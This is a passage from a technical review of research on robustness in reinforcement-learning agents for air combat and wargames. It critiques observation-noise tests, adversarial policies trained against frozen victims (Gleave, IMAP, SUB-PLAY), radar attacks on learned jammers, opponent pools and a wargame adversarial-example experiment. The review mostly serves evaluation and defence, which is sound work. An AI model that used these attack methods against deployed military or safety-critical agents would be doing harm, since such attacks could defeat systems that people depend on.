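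Because u and l cover every error in the box, the penalty prepares the agent for the worst one without an adversary in training. In the published algorithm, the agent flies on its true observations throughout training.

The size of the box is harder to justify. Kong and colleagues write that they set the range for each feature according to its standard deviation, but in the experiments ε is 0.1 for all 14 scaled numbers. For an angle, this allows an error of 36 degrees, which the hard turn described above would take more than two and a half seconds to cover. It is also more than the 30 degrees that separate a winning position from a neutral one. If they scaled speed by the simulator's limits of 50 and 250 m/s, the permitted error in speed is 20 m/s.

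A penalty over so large a box could in principle hurt performance, because the actor cannot distinguish a false difference of 36 degrees from a real one. The penalty therefore pushes it to issue similar commands in situations that really are 36 degrees apart, and an extreme penalty would produce an agent that flies the same way whatever it observes. Kong and colleagues tried κ at 0.1, 1 and 10 and found that larger values slowed training slightly but led to higher final rewards. Perhaps fairly coarse manoeuvres are enough to beat the search opponent, or perhaps the penalty also stabilised training. The result could also be due to chance, since they show only one training curve per setting.

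### What the tests found

Kong and colleagues tested the agent with κ = 1 in 1,000 fights between aircraft of equal performance, starting from random positions. With ε at 0.1 and the opponent searching four levels ahead, the agent won 63% of the fights and took 60 seconds on average to gain the advantage.

They then compared this agent with one trained in the same way but without the penalty, running 1,000 fights at each ε of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With exact observations both agents won about 80%, so the penalty did not visibly reduce performance. As ε grew, the unpenalised agent's win rate fell to about 40%, while the penalised agent's stayed fairly stable. They also tested both agents against an opponent that searched between one and six levels ahead. Both won less often against the deeper search, but the penalised agent's win rate fell more slowly. The same group's *Air combat autonomous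 maneuver decision for one-on-one within visual range engagement* (2020) treated strong opponents as a separate problem.

The win rates of 63% and about 80% are hard to reconcile. Over 1,000 fights, chance explains a difference of only a few points, and an ε of 0.1 should hardly matter if the penalised agent really is stable. One possible reason is that the robustness tests kept the stronger aircraft that the agent had in training, but Kong and colleagues do not state which aircraft they used in those tests. This does not undermine the comparison between the two agents if both flew under the same conditions, but the 80% is a poor guide to how good either agent is.

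The errors in these tests were almost certainly random. Kong and colleagues define the error set to allow either random or hostile disturbances, and write that they use a random one. They also name no attack method in describing the robustness tests, and they would have needed one to find the worst error. They don't say whether the simulator drew a new error at every decision or kept one for a whole fight, which matters because errors that change constantly tend to cancel out over a turn.

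The comparison suggests that an ordinary agent does much worse when its sensors are very noisy, and that the penalty helps a great deal. A worst-case test would instead show whether some error within the same limits, chosen afresh in each situation, makes the agent lose. For a simple policy that weights 14 inputs equally, the worst error moves the command about 6.5 times as far as a typical random one. The penalised agent may well do better than its rival in a worst-case test too, since the penalty targets the worst case, but its stable win rate under noise cannot establish that.

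Kong and colleagues do not report the final widths u − l of the trained agent. These widths would have provided a partial check without running an attack, because they limit how far any error in the box can move the agent's commands. Turning them into a guaranteed win rate would still require the very loose bound on value.

### Later agents and random noise

Later Chinese work on dogfighting agents with imperfect observations has mostly treated the imperfection as noise. The fullest test is in *Autonomous Maneuvering Decision-Making Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Based on Soft Actor-Critic* (2026), by Quan, Cao and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha. It compares two learning methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). TD3 is a refinement of DDPG and, like DDPG, outputs one exact action. SAC draws its actions from a distribution and earns a bonus in training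 for keeping that distribution broad.

Both agents took 27 numbers as input and issued the same three kinds of command as Kong's agent. They fought a search-based opponent that chose from 27 manoeuvres. Each side lost health points while it was in the other's firing zone. Quan and colleagues trained each method five times, for 50,000 episodes per run. They then tested the agents in 100 fights with exact observations, 100 with weak Gaussian noise on the inputs and 100 with strong noise, using the same starting positions and noise for both agents. The table shows the share of fights won.

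| Agent | No noise | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| TD3 | 76% | 75% | 72% |

In Quan and colleagues' experiment, SAC won more often than TD3 at every noise level. It looks like the better agent, but the results leave open whether it is also more robust to sensor error, as they conclude. Their significance tests compare the two agents at a given noise level, whereas robustness concerns how much each agent's win rate falls as noise increases. SAC's fell by three points and TD3's by four. With 100 fights per cell, the margin of error on each win rate is around seven to nine points, so neither loss is distinguishable from zero.

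The noise may also have been easier to cope with than real sensor error. Quan and colleagues do not give its standard deviations. They also added noise to each input independently, although many of the inputs repeat the same information. For example, the network receives both the distance to the opponent and the three coordinate differences that determine it. A real radar that misjudged the distance would get all of these wrong together, whereas with independent errors the network can compare the readings and partly correct them.

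Other groups have given the agent a memory. In *Perception Error-resistant Air Combat Maneuvering Decisions Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Li and Chen (2024) combine PPO with a gated recurrent unit, a network that carries information from one time step to the next, and report better decisions under perception errors. *Intelligent maneuver decision-making for UAVs using the TD3–LSTM reinforcement learning algorithm* (2025), from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, pairs TD3 with an LSTM, another recurrent network, to handle uncertain information. Yang, Li and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing feed a sequence of past states and actions to a transformer in *Close-range Air Combat Autonomous Maneuver Decision-Making of UAV Based on TD3-Transformer*, and claim greater robustness to disturbed observations.

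Memory is a sensible way to handle random noise. If an agent averages 25 independent readings of a quantity that hardly changes, the typical error falls to a fifth of that of a single reading. But averaging does not reduce a constant bias, such as a heading that always reads five degrees too high. An adversary could introduce such a bias, so good results under random noise may overstate how much memory helps against attack.

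Another approach estimates the error and removes it before the decision. In *考虑测量误差的高超声速飞行器抗干扰追逃博弈*, a study of pursuit and evasion between hypersonic vehicles, 张, 王 and colleagues (2026) at Beihang model errors in the measured distance and two line-of-sight angles. An observer, a component that infers hidden quantities from how the system behaves, compensates for these errors. A separate layer then computes the evasive manoeuvre from the equations of a two-player game, using adaptive dynamic programming, a relative of reinforcement learning. The vehicles are much faster than the fighters in the other studies. This method avoids having to make the decision rule less responsive, but it relies on a model of the errors, and errors caused by an enemy need not fit that model.

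Some papers with "robust" or "robustness" in their titles deal with unfamiliar opponents rather than false observations. *Augmenting the robustness of tactical maneuver decision making* (2025), also from Beihang, achieves robustness by training against a varied population of opponents. *Robust close range air combat maneuver decision making method* (2025) uses a model of the opponent's strategy and reports an average win rate of 64%.

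Few, if any, published studies report worst-case attacks on the observations of a dogfighting agent, and none of those above does. The nearest aviation example is *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022), which applies gradient attacks to agents outside air combat. Because an adversary that alters every observation is more likely to be detected, the adversary in this study chooses at each time step whether to attack, looking for the moments when a false observation would harm the agent most.

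### Can an enemy alter what an agent observes?

One objection to applying observation attacks to air combat is that an enemy pilot has no access to the data passing from a fighter's sensors to its computer. Most research on these attacks assumes such access. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who can reach the agent's observation channels directly or infer them. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) assumes the attacker has the victim's value function or policy and read access to its memory. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game running on a compromised computer, but much less so for an aircraft in flight.

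Testing agents against altered observations can be useful even without an enemy who alters them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats altered observations as a way to simulate sensor errors and prepare agents for them. An agent that can withstand the worst error of a given size would also withstand a badly calibrated radar whose errors stay within that size. Passing such a test is therefore very informative, though in practice testers can only approximate the worst error. A failure is harder to interpret because the error that defeated the agent may be one that no sensor would produce.

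An enemy can also sometimes shape an observation without touching the victim's equipment. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology (2026) studied how a radar can attack a jammer that uses DRL to choose how to disrupt it. The jammer has to listen to the radar's pulses to respond to them, so the radar controls part of what the jammer observes. The radar can adjust its pulse parameters to lead the jammer into a poor choice.

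In this study, the radar has no access to the jammer's network. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore train a substitute network to imitate the jammer from recorded demonstrations, and use its gradient to find misleading pulses. The search takes progressively smaller steps. After each one, it resets any out-of-range parameter to the nearest limit so that the radar can still transmit the pulse. The researchers report that the altered pulses disrupted the learned jammers and improved the radar's detection in simulation.

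They call the method black-box, but it also aligns the substitute's parameters with those of the victim. An outsider would probably not know the victim's parameters, and the attack's success may depend on them. The example also does not quite match the SA-MDP, because the radar actually transmits a different pulse, which the jammer may measure correctly. The radar exploits the jammer's decision rule by changing its own behaviour, so the attack falls somewhere between a false observation and an adversarial opponent.

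An attacker could also interfere through data links. Shang and Cai, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Guidance Strategy Against Cyber-Attacks*, consider missiles that depend on guidance commands from the ground. They build the effects of attacks on those commands into a robust Markov decision process, a model that allows for uncertainty in how the situation will develop, and train a version of PPO on it. In their simulations, the missile intercepted manoeuvring targets under a range of attacks. Because the corrupted data come from outside the vehicle, the study supports planning for remote interference but does not show that an attacker could alter what a fighter's own sensors report.

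In a dogfight, this evidence justifies a much smaller attack than the box of input errors in Kong's study. Seven of that agent's 14 inputs describe its own aircraft and would come mainly from its own instruments, which, apart from satellite navigation, an opponent could hardly influence. The other seven describe the opponent, and jamming or decoys might distort some of them. If all 14 inputs mattered equally, limiting the attacker to seven would halve the worst possible shift in the agent's commands. The attacker also could not choose the seven errors freely. A false distance, for example, moves the opponent's apparent position along one line but does not change its apparent roll angle. A heading that jumps by 36 degrees between two decisions would be physically implausible, and a simple filter could reject it.

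A jammer fails as soon as it picks the wrong technique, but an aircraft that receives one bad command has barely begun to turn when the next one arrives. An attacker in a dogfight would probably have to deceive the agent consistently for several seconds, so the jamming result is a weak guide to how much damage to expect.

It is a better guide to combat beyond visual range, where the agent depends heavily on radar and cannot observe its opponent up close. The simulated F-16 of Lv and colleagues also carries a warning receiver, which, like the jammer, detects signals that the enemy chooses to send. But the simulation would need a model of measurement error before it could be used for such a test.

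The two agents in Kong's comparison would be good subjects for a close-combat test. A tester could alter only the seven readings about the opponent, keep them consistent with one another and with how an aircraft moves, and base the limits on the changes on the accuracy of real sensors instead of using 0.1 throughout. If the penalised agent kept its lead under a strong attack of this kind, that would be much better evidence of robustness than its results under random noise.

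## Opponents trained to beat one particular agent

An adversarial policy attacks an agent through the way the opponent flies, so it is available even to an enemy who can barely influence a fighter's sensors. Most of the evidence on such policies comes from simulated robots and games. Chinese air-combat research groups have put more effort into training agents against many different opponents, which may make an agent harder to beat but does not test it against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

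### Freezing the victim

The standard model of a fight between two decision-makers is a Markov game, an MDP in which the next state and the rewards depend on both players' actions. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of reaching state s′ from state s when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action b. The attacker freezes the victim's policy π, so b always comes from the same rule. The game then shrinks to an MDP with one player:

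T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

As in learned attacks on observations, the victim is part of the simulator, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for a policy that beats it. Here, the attacker takes ordinary actions instead of changing the victim's input.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the method in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They used PPO to train a network from scratch against the frozen victim, with a positive reward at the end of an episode for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. The attacker could play the victim any number of times but had no access to its weights. Because results vary between training runs, they trained five adversaries per victim and kept the best. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

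A frozen victim is a realistic target because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, since further learning could introduce new faults. A frozen model cannot change its behaviour after a few defeats. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a manufacturer that sells the same robot or drone software to many customers and updates it every few months. An attacker who obtains one copy can train against it until the next update, and the resulting policy would threaten every customer.

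### Best response and exploitability

The policy that does best against a given fixed policy is its best response. In the frozen game, this is simply the optimal policy of the attacker's MDP. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same average payoff, called the value of the game. The exploitability of a policy π is

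max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

where u(π′, π) is the opponent's average payoff when it plays π′ against π, and v is the opponent's payoff at equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this measure differs from average performance. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The victim plays rock in 50% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%.

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (30%) | Against scissors (20%) | Opponent's average |
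|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Against a pool with equal numbers of these three opponents, the victim averages exactly zero, as it would if it played each tactic a third of the time. But the best response to the victim is paper, which gains 0.3 per game. The value of this game is zero, so the victim's exploitability is 0.3. If it played the tactics equally often, its exploitability would be zero.

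The choice of pool can make the victim look even better. If nobody in the pool plays paper, and rock and scissors are equally common, the victim gains 0.15 per game on average. A tester who saw only those results would conclude that the victim was better than its opponents, but an attacker could learn that paper wins on average by playing the victim a few hundred times.

A simulated dogfight allows too many tactics to list, so nobody can compute the best response to the victim exactly. A trained adversary's result gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. As with gradient attacks on observations, a failed attack is little evidence that the victim is robust.

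### Why self-play can miss a weakness

The three-tactic game also shows how self-play can cycle. Suppose an agent that always plays rock trains against a frozen copy of itself until it wins. It learns to play paper. Its next opponent is a copy that plays paper, so it learns scissors, and then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, yet each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

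Training against a pool of old copies, the usual remedy, does not always correct a bias. If the pool contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, every policy averages zero against it, including one that always plays rock, so the 50/30/20 agent has no incentive to change. Matching the agent more often with opponents that beat it would help, but only if the pool contains paper players. The agent would then meet them more often and choose rock less.

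Gleave and colleagues note that self-play with neural networks may never converge, or may converge to a local equilibrium, where small changes to either policy bring no gain but a very different policy would win. Ma and colleagues add that even approximating an equilibrium in a contest between several agents is at least as hard as solving PPAD-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. That result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games small enough to write out as a table, which linear programming solves efficiently. In a duel between two aircraft, the obstacle is the number of possible situations and manoeuvres.

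### The first adversarial policies

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat existing agents in four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. Other researchers had trained those agents in self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

In You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The best adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

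The researchers then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's observed position with a fixed, typical one. This "masked" runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse against the normal opponent, as expected of a runner that cannot see the other player. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed, and had no general skill at blocking.

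They also tried to repair the runner by training it further. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Original adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both blockers | 57% | about 10% |

Retraining a runner against the adversary alone also cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play the normal opponent. When the researchers repeated the attack on both kinds of retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They did so by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining removed the runners' weakness to confusing behavior, and that repeated rounds of retraining with many opponents might protect against more kinds of attack.

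The attack was weaker in other games. In a sumo match between humanoids, an adversary that falls over loses, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did worse still when the wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. In the humanoid game, 24 numbers describe an opponent's joints, compared with 15 in the ant game. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

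Even very strong agents can have such weaknesses. Ma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Tony Wang and others on Go programs that play better than human champions. The adversarial policies won more than 77% of their games against these programs but lost to ordinary amateurs.

### Searching more widely for weaknesses

An attacker that receives a reward only at the end of a won game may go a long time without learning anything, because random variation in its actions seldom leads to a win. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, deal with this by also rewarding the attacker for exploring. City University of Hong Kong led the work, with co-authors at Xi'an Jiaotong University, Fudan, Tsinghua and Tencent. Their method, Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP), maximises

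J = J_attack + τ · J_bonus

where J_attack measures how often the attacker makes the victim fail, and τ sets the weight of the bonus. Zheng and colleagues tested four bonuses:

- State coverage rewards the attacker for spreading its latest games over as many situations as possible. The measure is entropy, −Σ d(s) ln d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in situation s.
- Policy coverage also uses entropy, but counts the situations from all earlier rounds of training, so returning to familiar ones earns little.
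- Risk rewards the attacker for drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state. By default this is the victim's starting position, since a runner that is still there has achieved nothing.
- Divergence rewards the attacker for behaving differently from its own past versions.

A simulated robot almost never encounters exactly the same situation twice, so the attacker cannot judge how familiar a situation is by counting visits. It instead measures the distance to similar situations in its records, and a large distance means the situation is unfamiliar.

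A bonus can also distract the attacker from winning. IMAP therefore sets τ = 1/(1 + λ) and raises λ when the attacker's success rate falls. For example, if the success rate drops by 10 percentage points and the step size is 5, λ rises from 0 to 0.5 and τ falls from 1 to 0.67. Because the formula reduces the bonus only when the success rate falls, an attacker that improved steadily would keep the full bonus throughout training, rather than shifting gradually from exploring to winning as Zheng and colleagues describe.

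In You Shall Not Pass, the version with policy coverage and an adaptive τ won 83.91% of games, compared with 59.64% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. The blocker learned to intercept the runner instead of collapsing on the ground. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the same version raised the goalkeeper's success rate from 47.02% to 56.96%.

Both gains may be smaller than they look. Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% in the first game with their own method, perhaps because they chose the best of five adversaries. In the second game, they found that goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all won 30% to 50% of the time, so 57% is not much of an improvement.

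The bonus has two parts, one for new behaviour by the attacker and one for new situations for the victim. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave all the weight to the first part, and the attacker's win rate fell back to about 60%. Putting the victim in new situations therefore seems to matter more than varying the attacker's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their conclusion does not fit their formula.

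IMAP can also act as an observation attack, in which the trained attacker makes small changes to the victim's input. Zheng and colleagues tested this version on agents that other researchers had made more robust. A Hopper robot trained with WocaR had an average return of 3,616 without attack, 3,633 under random noise and 1,646 under IMAP with the policy-coverage bonus. Across three robots, the best of the four bonuses cut the WocaR agents' returns by 34% to 54%.

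No single bonus was best against every victim. For example, the risk bonus worked best against one hardened Ant robot, and policy coverage worked best against a Walker robot hardened in the same way. Zheng and colleagues recommend trying all four, which is sensible for testers, but counting only the best result favors IMAP in the comparison with earlier methods. IMAP beat its main rival on 15 of 22 victims by that count, and the best of four attempts is likely to beat a single attempt now and then by luck.

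### Attackers that see only part of the fight

The methods described so far assume that the attacker observes the whole situation, which is unlikely in a battle. Ma and colleagues developed SUB-PLAY for attackers with a partial view. Half of the researchers are at Zhejiang University, and others are at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and the China Academy of Engineering Physics. SUB-PLAY targets a team of agents instead of a single one, and the team's members see everything.

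SUB-PLAY splits the game into cases by how many members of the victim team the attacker can see, and the attacker trains a separate policy for each. With three victims, there are four cases, from none visible to all three. During a game, each attacking agent counts the visible victims and switches to the matching policy.

Some cases are much rarer than others. If each of three victims is visible 75% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none is visible is 0.25³, or about 1.6%, while the chance of seeing all three is about 42%. The policy for the rare case would get very little training data. SUB-PLAY therefore copies some of the recorded experience from one case to another, more often when the receiving case is rare and the two cases are similar. It also keeps the best version of each policy so far, because performance fluctuates during training.

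Ma and colleagues tested SUB-PLAY in two simple flat worlds where slow predators chase faster prey. The attacker controlled the prey, and the victims were predators trained in self-play. The researchers scored the predators on a combination of how often they caught the prey and how often they collided with it. The attack reduced this score to 52% of normal when predators were hidden from the prey at random, 56% when the prey could see only a limited distance, and 59% when a forest concealed whatever was inside it.

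One set of experiments pitted two prey against three predators, with each predator hidden a quarter of the time. Prey trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues were caught in 78% of games. Splitting the game into cases weakened the attack, raising the figure to 83%, because the rare cases had too little data. Sharing experience between cases lowered it to 62%, which was most of the improvement, and also keeping the best policies lowered it to 58%.

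The same predators caught the adversarial prey in 63% of games when the prey had a full view and in 64% when the prey could see no predators. The prey typically ran to the edge of the map at full speed and stayed there, dodging when they could. Ma and colleagues suggest that the reward alone was enough to find this weakness in the predators. Because the prey did not need to see much, these two worlds are a fairly easy test of how an attacker copes with limited information.

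The attack worked mainly against the predators it had trained against. Compared with prey that followed a simple script, SUB-PLAY cut the chance of being caught by those predators from 94% to 56% when the prey could see only a short distance. Against scripted predators, it raised the chance from 23% to 28%. A weakness in one agent may therefore be a poor guide to weaknesses in another.

Ma and colleagues tried three defences. Five rounds of retraining the predators did not stop the attack, and continuing to fine-tune them after deployment weakened it only slightly. The third defence had the predators switch between several policies. This changed the strength of the attack by less than 0.3% when the attacker had trained against all the policies. When the attacker had trained against only a third of them, the attack was weaker in 26 of 30 settings, by as much as 43%, and slightly stronger in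 the other four. Switching policies therefore helps mainly if the defender can keep some of them secret.

Training one set of adversarial prey took about 2.4% as long as training the predators. This makes it quick to repeat an attack after every defence, and just as quick for developers to look for weaknesses before attackers do.

### Worst-case opponents in air-combat training

In a separate 2020 paper, Kong and colleagues used a version of MADDPG to prepare an agent for hostile opponents during training. In MADDPG, each aircraft has its own actor and a critic that sees the actions of both aircraft. Kong and colleagues argue that in strongly competitive settings, MADDPG tends to produce fragile strategies that work only against one particular equilibrium. They therefore added a "minimax" module that estimates the most harmful small change in the opponent's behaviour.

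The module resembles one that Li and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, and Kong and colleagues probably adapted it. Write Q(s, a, b) for the agent's value when it issues command a and the opponent issues command b. Methods of this kind replace b with

b′ = b − η ∇_b Q(s, a, b)

where η is a small step size. The gradient gives the change in b that lowers the agent's value fastest, and the agent learns to do well even after that change. A search over every possible command would be far too slow, so one step along the gradient stands in for it.

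This method is limited because b′ stays close to b. The agent learns to handle an opponent that turns a little harder or accelerates a little later than expected, but may never meet one with a completely different plan. Small changes to a normal blocker's movements, for example, would probably not produce the humanoid that wins by lying on the ground. Kong and colleagues report that the algorithm was effective in simulation tests of convergence and policy quality. In their abstract, they do not mention training an opponent against the finished agent, so the study supports minimax training as a way to learn but gives little evidence about what remains exploitable afterwards.

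### Opponent pools in air combat

Other groups rely on variety. *Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven Integrating Design Methodology for Air Combat Strategy* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built at the Institute of Automation for China's first national air-combat AI competition. Each side has one crewed aircraft and four drones, with 12 missiles between them, and both sides see everything. A side that loses its crewed aircraft or runs out of missiles loses the game.

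Feng and colleagues used programs by 12 of the competition's last 16 teams as opponents. Some followed hand-written rules and others had learned from data. Feng and colleagues first wrote a rule-based agent with adjustable styles, let it play the 12 programs, and trained a network to copy its decisions. They then improved the network with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, while it played against the teams' programs.

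The training method matches the agent more often with opponents it struggles to beat. If its win rate against an opponent is x, it meets that opponent with a probability proportional to e^(−x). An opponent it beats 30% of the time comes up about 1.8 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, used (1 − x)^p instead. With p = 2, the harder opponent would come up 49 times as often. Feng and colleagues chose the gentler rule so that the agent would keep meeting weaker opponents and not forget how to beat them.

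The finished agent won more than 70% of its games against the 12 teams. This is a strong result against programs that other people had written to win a competition, and much better evidence than a test against the developers' own scripts. The agent had trained against the same teams, though, and their programs did not adapt to it. The win rate shows that the agent learned to beat these programs, but not how much another team could gain by studying it.

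In the games between the teams, Feng and colleagues found that some styles do well against certain opponents and poorly against others, and they doubt that any strategy beats all the rest. An agent with a good average result could therefore still do poorly against an opponent unlike any in the pool.

In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026), also from the Institute of Automation, let the pool grow during training. Their agent, ACE-MAPPO, commands two aircraft against two others beyond visual range, in an area of 200 by 100 km. Each aircraft carries four missiles. Every 20 episodes, the method makes five slightly altered copies of the policy and tests each over ten rounds. If the best copy clearly outperforms the current policy, the method moves the policy's weights part of the way towards that copy's weights.

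The pool starts with a rule-based agent from the same laboratory. At the end of each of these rounds, the current policy plays the rule-based agent, and joins the pool as a new opponent if it wins more than half of the games. The pool holds up to 50 opponents. The win rate of each opponent against the rule-based agent also serves as its difficulty, D. Training picks opponents with a probability proportional to

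exp( −(D − μ)² / 2σ² )

where μ is the current target difficulty and σ sets how far the choice may stray from it. Each time the agent passes the 50% test, μ rises by 0.01, up to a limit of 0.8. The agent thus meets harder opponents as it improves.

This scale assumes that an opponent that does better against the rule-based agent is harder for every agent to beat. Suppose that in the three-tactic game the rule-based agent always plays rock. The learning agent discovers paper and wins. A version that played scissors would beat paper but lose to the rule-based agent, so it would never enter the pool. Training would then continue against rock and increasingly refined versions of paper. Real air combat is more complicated, but if its tactics also beat each other in a circle, as the competition games suggest, this curriculum could exclude the opponents that the agent most needs to train against.

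Li and colleagues report that ACE-MAPPO's win rate reached about 90% late in training, measured over the most recent 100 episodes. It then played 1,000 games against each of four agents trained with other methods and clearly beat all four. Those agents had trained on the same kind of curriculum, and none had trained against ACE-MAPPO. The tests show that ACE-MAPPO learned better than its rivals from similar opponents, but this does not fully support the claim of robustness.

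A high win rate can be misleading. When Li and colleagues removed the curriculum and trained the agent against opponents of fixed difficulty, it also reached a high win rate, which they attribute to overfitting to a single strategy. By the same reasoning, the full agent's win rate might partly reflect overfitting to the strategies in its pool.

An agent can also model its opponent and adjust, as in *Robust Close-Range Air Combat Maneuver Decision-Making Method Based on Opponent Modeling*. This probably makes it harder to exploit with one repeated trick. But its way of adapting is still fixed once training ends, so an adversary could learn to mislead it early in a fight and then change tactics.

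### The closest thing to a direct test

Among these air-combat studies, a preliminary experiment by Feng and colleagues is the most like an adversarial-policy test. Before training agents against all 12 teams, they trained agents against individual teams, whose programs stayed fixed. In effect, each program was the victim of an agent trained to beat it.

After 30 million steps, the agent trained against OP2, one of the strongest teams, earned a reward of about 50. Against OP6, a weaker team, the reward reached about 200 in much less time. OP3 and OP4 had similar scores for teamwork, defence, attack, formation and range, but the agent earned about 100 against OP3 and only about 50 against OP4. Feng and colleagues explain that OP3 had an obvious flaw and that reinforcement learning is good at finding such weak points.

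Two programs that looked about equally capable turned out to be unequally exploitable. The evidence is limited, since the researchers compare rewards instead of win rates and do not describe the flaw. They treat this kind of training as a problem to avoid, because an agent that relies on one opponent's flaw will do badly against others. That same reliance makes the training useful to a tester. Feng and colleagues could have run the same procedure on their own finished agent, but the experiments they describe do not include it.

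It is hard to predict from the robot experiments how often an opponent trained this way would defeat an air-combat agent. ACE-MAPPO observes only six numbers about the nearest enemy aircraft and five about the nearest missile, while an agent in humanoid sumo observes 24 numbers about its opponent's joints. If Gleave and colleagues' explanation is right, this gives an opponent fewer ways to confuse ACE-MAPPO. An aircraft also cannot take up bizarre positions as freely as a humanoid can, because it has to stay in the air and keep its speed.

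However, ACE-MAPPO's compact observation includes nothing about the second enemy aircraft, although the fight is two against two. An opposing team trained against it could learn to exploit this omission without sending any false signal. Testing this would take a modest amount of training. ACE-MAPPO trained for 2,500 episodes, and in the robot and predator experiments an adversary needed only a small fraction of its victim's training.

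## Attacks on wargame and command agents

A wargame agent bases its orders on a picture of the whole battlefield. A tester can corrupt that picture for the entire force or for a single unit, or make software misidentify what a sensor has detected. Researchers in China and the United States have simulated all three attacks, but the Chinese study that deals most directly with wargames did not attack a learned decision-maker.

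### A recognition failure in a commercial wargame

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples in Wargames* (Chen, 2022) proposed attacking a wargame's AI modules with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a neural network err. Yuwei Chen, then at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, presents the study as the first to trace such attacks through the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of command in which a side repeatedly gathers information, interprets it, chooses a course of action and carries it out. According to the abstract, the attacks disrupted several activities in several steps of the loop and prevented the game's goals from being reached. The abstract does not name the steps or the software.

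Chen's *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* describes an experiment in full, but organises it around the six steps of a military "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It and the wargame paper are probably versions of one study. The wargame paper's record places it on pages 100–106 of a 2022 workshop's proceedings. CVF's list of that workshop's papers, *The Art of Robustness* (2022), has the military paper on pages 100–107 and no other paper by Yuwei Chen.

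Chen models the duration of the kill chain as the sum of the times for its six steps, and argues that adversarial examples would lengthen the find, fix, target and assess steps. Chen assumes these increases, so the longer total follows from the assumption and is not a finding.

The experiment runs in Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame. Blue attacks an airfield that red defends, and a blue reconnaissance drone has to identify the target before the fighters can strike it. A coefficient represents how fully the drone can detect and identify the target. Chen set it to 1 for normal games and to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9 for games in which the airfield was assumed to carry an adversarial pattern.

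| Measure | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate the target | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition lost | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of the mission | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Result for blue | target destroyed | mission abandoned |

In the second game, the drone could not identify the target until it was about 3 nautical miles away, and red's air defences then shot it down. Chen says the damage occurred in the find and fix steps, which correspond roughly to observing and orienting in the OODA loop. The experiment gave blue's commander worse information but did not interfere directly with deciding or acting.

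Chen's account of the game mentions an AI module that fails to recognise the building, but the simulation only lowers the coefficient, so the experiment attacked neither a learned policy nor an image classifier. Camouflage netting or fog that lowered the coefficient by as much would have had the same effect. The result shows how heavily this mission depended on early reconnaissance, but not how likely a real adversarial pattern is to stop a drone from recognising a building.

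The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen reports one set of results for each condition and does not give the value drawn for the coefficient. A value of 0.9 might have changed little and 0.1 a great deal. The premise is reasonable, since Chen cites a 2021 study that altered radar images so that networks mistook tanks for other objects. But testing the whole chain would require a real recognition network, to measure how often the pattern fools it, and a learned commander, to measure how well it copes when identification fails.

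### Choosing which unit to mislead

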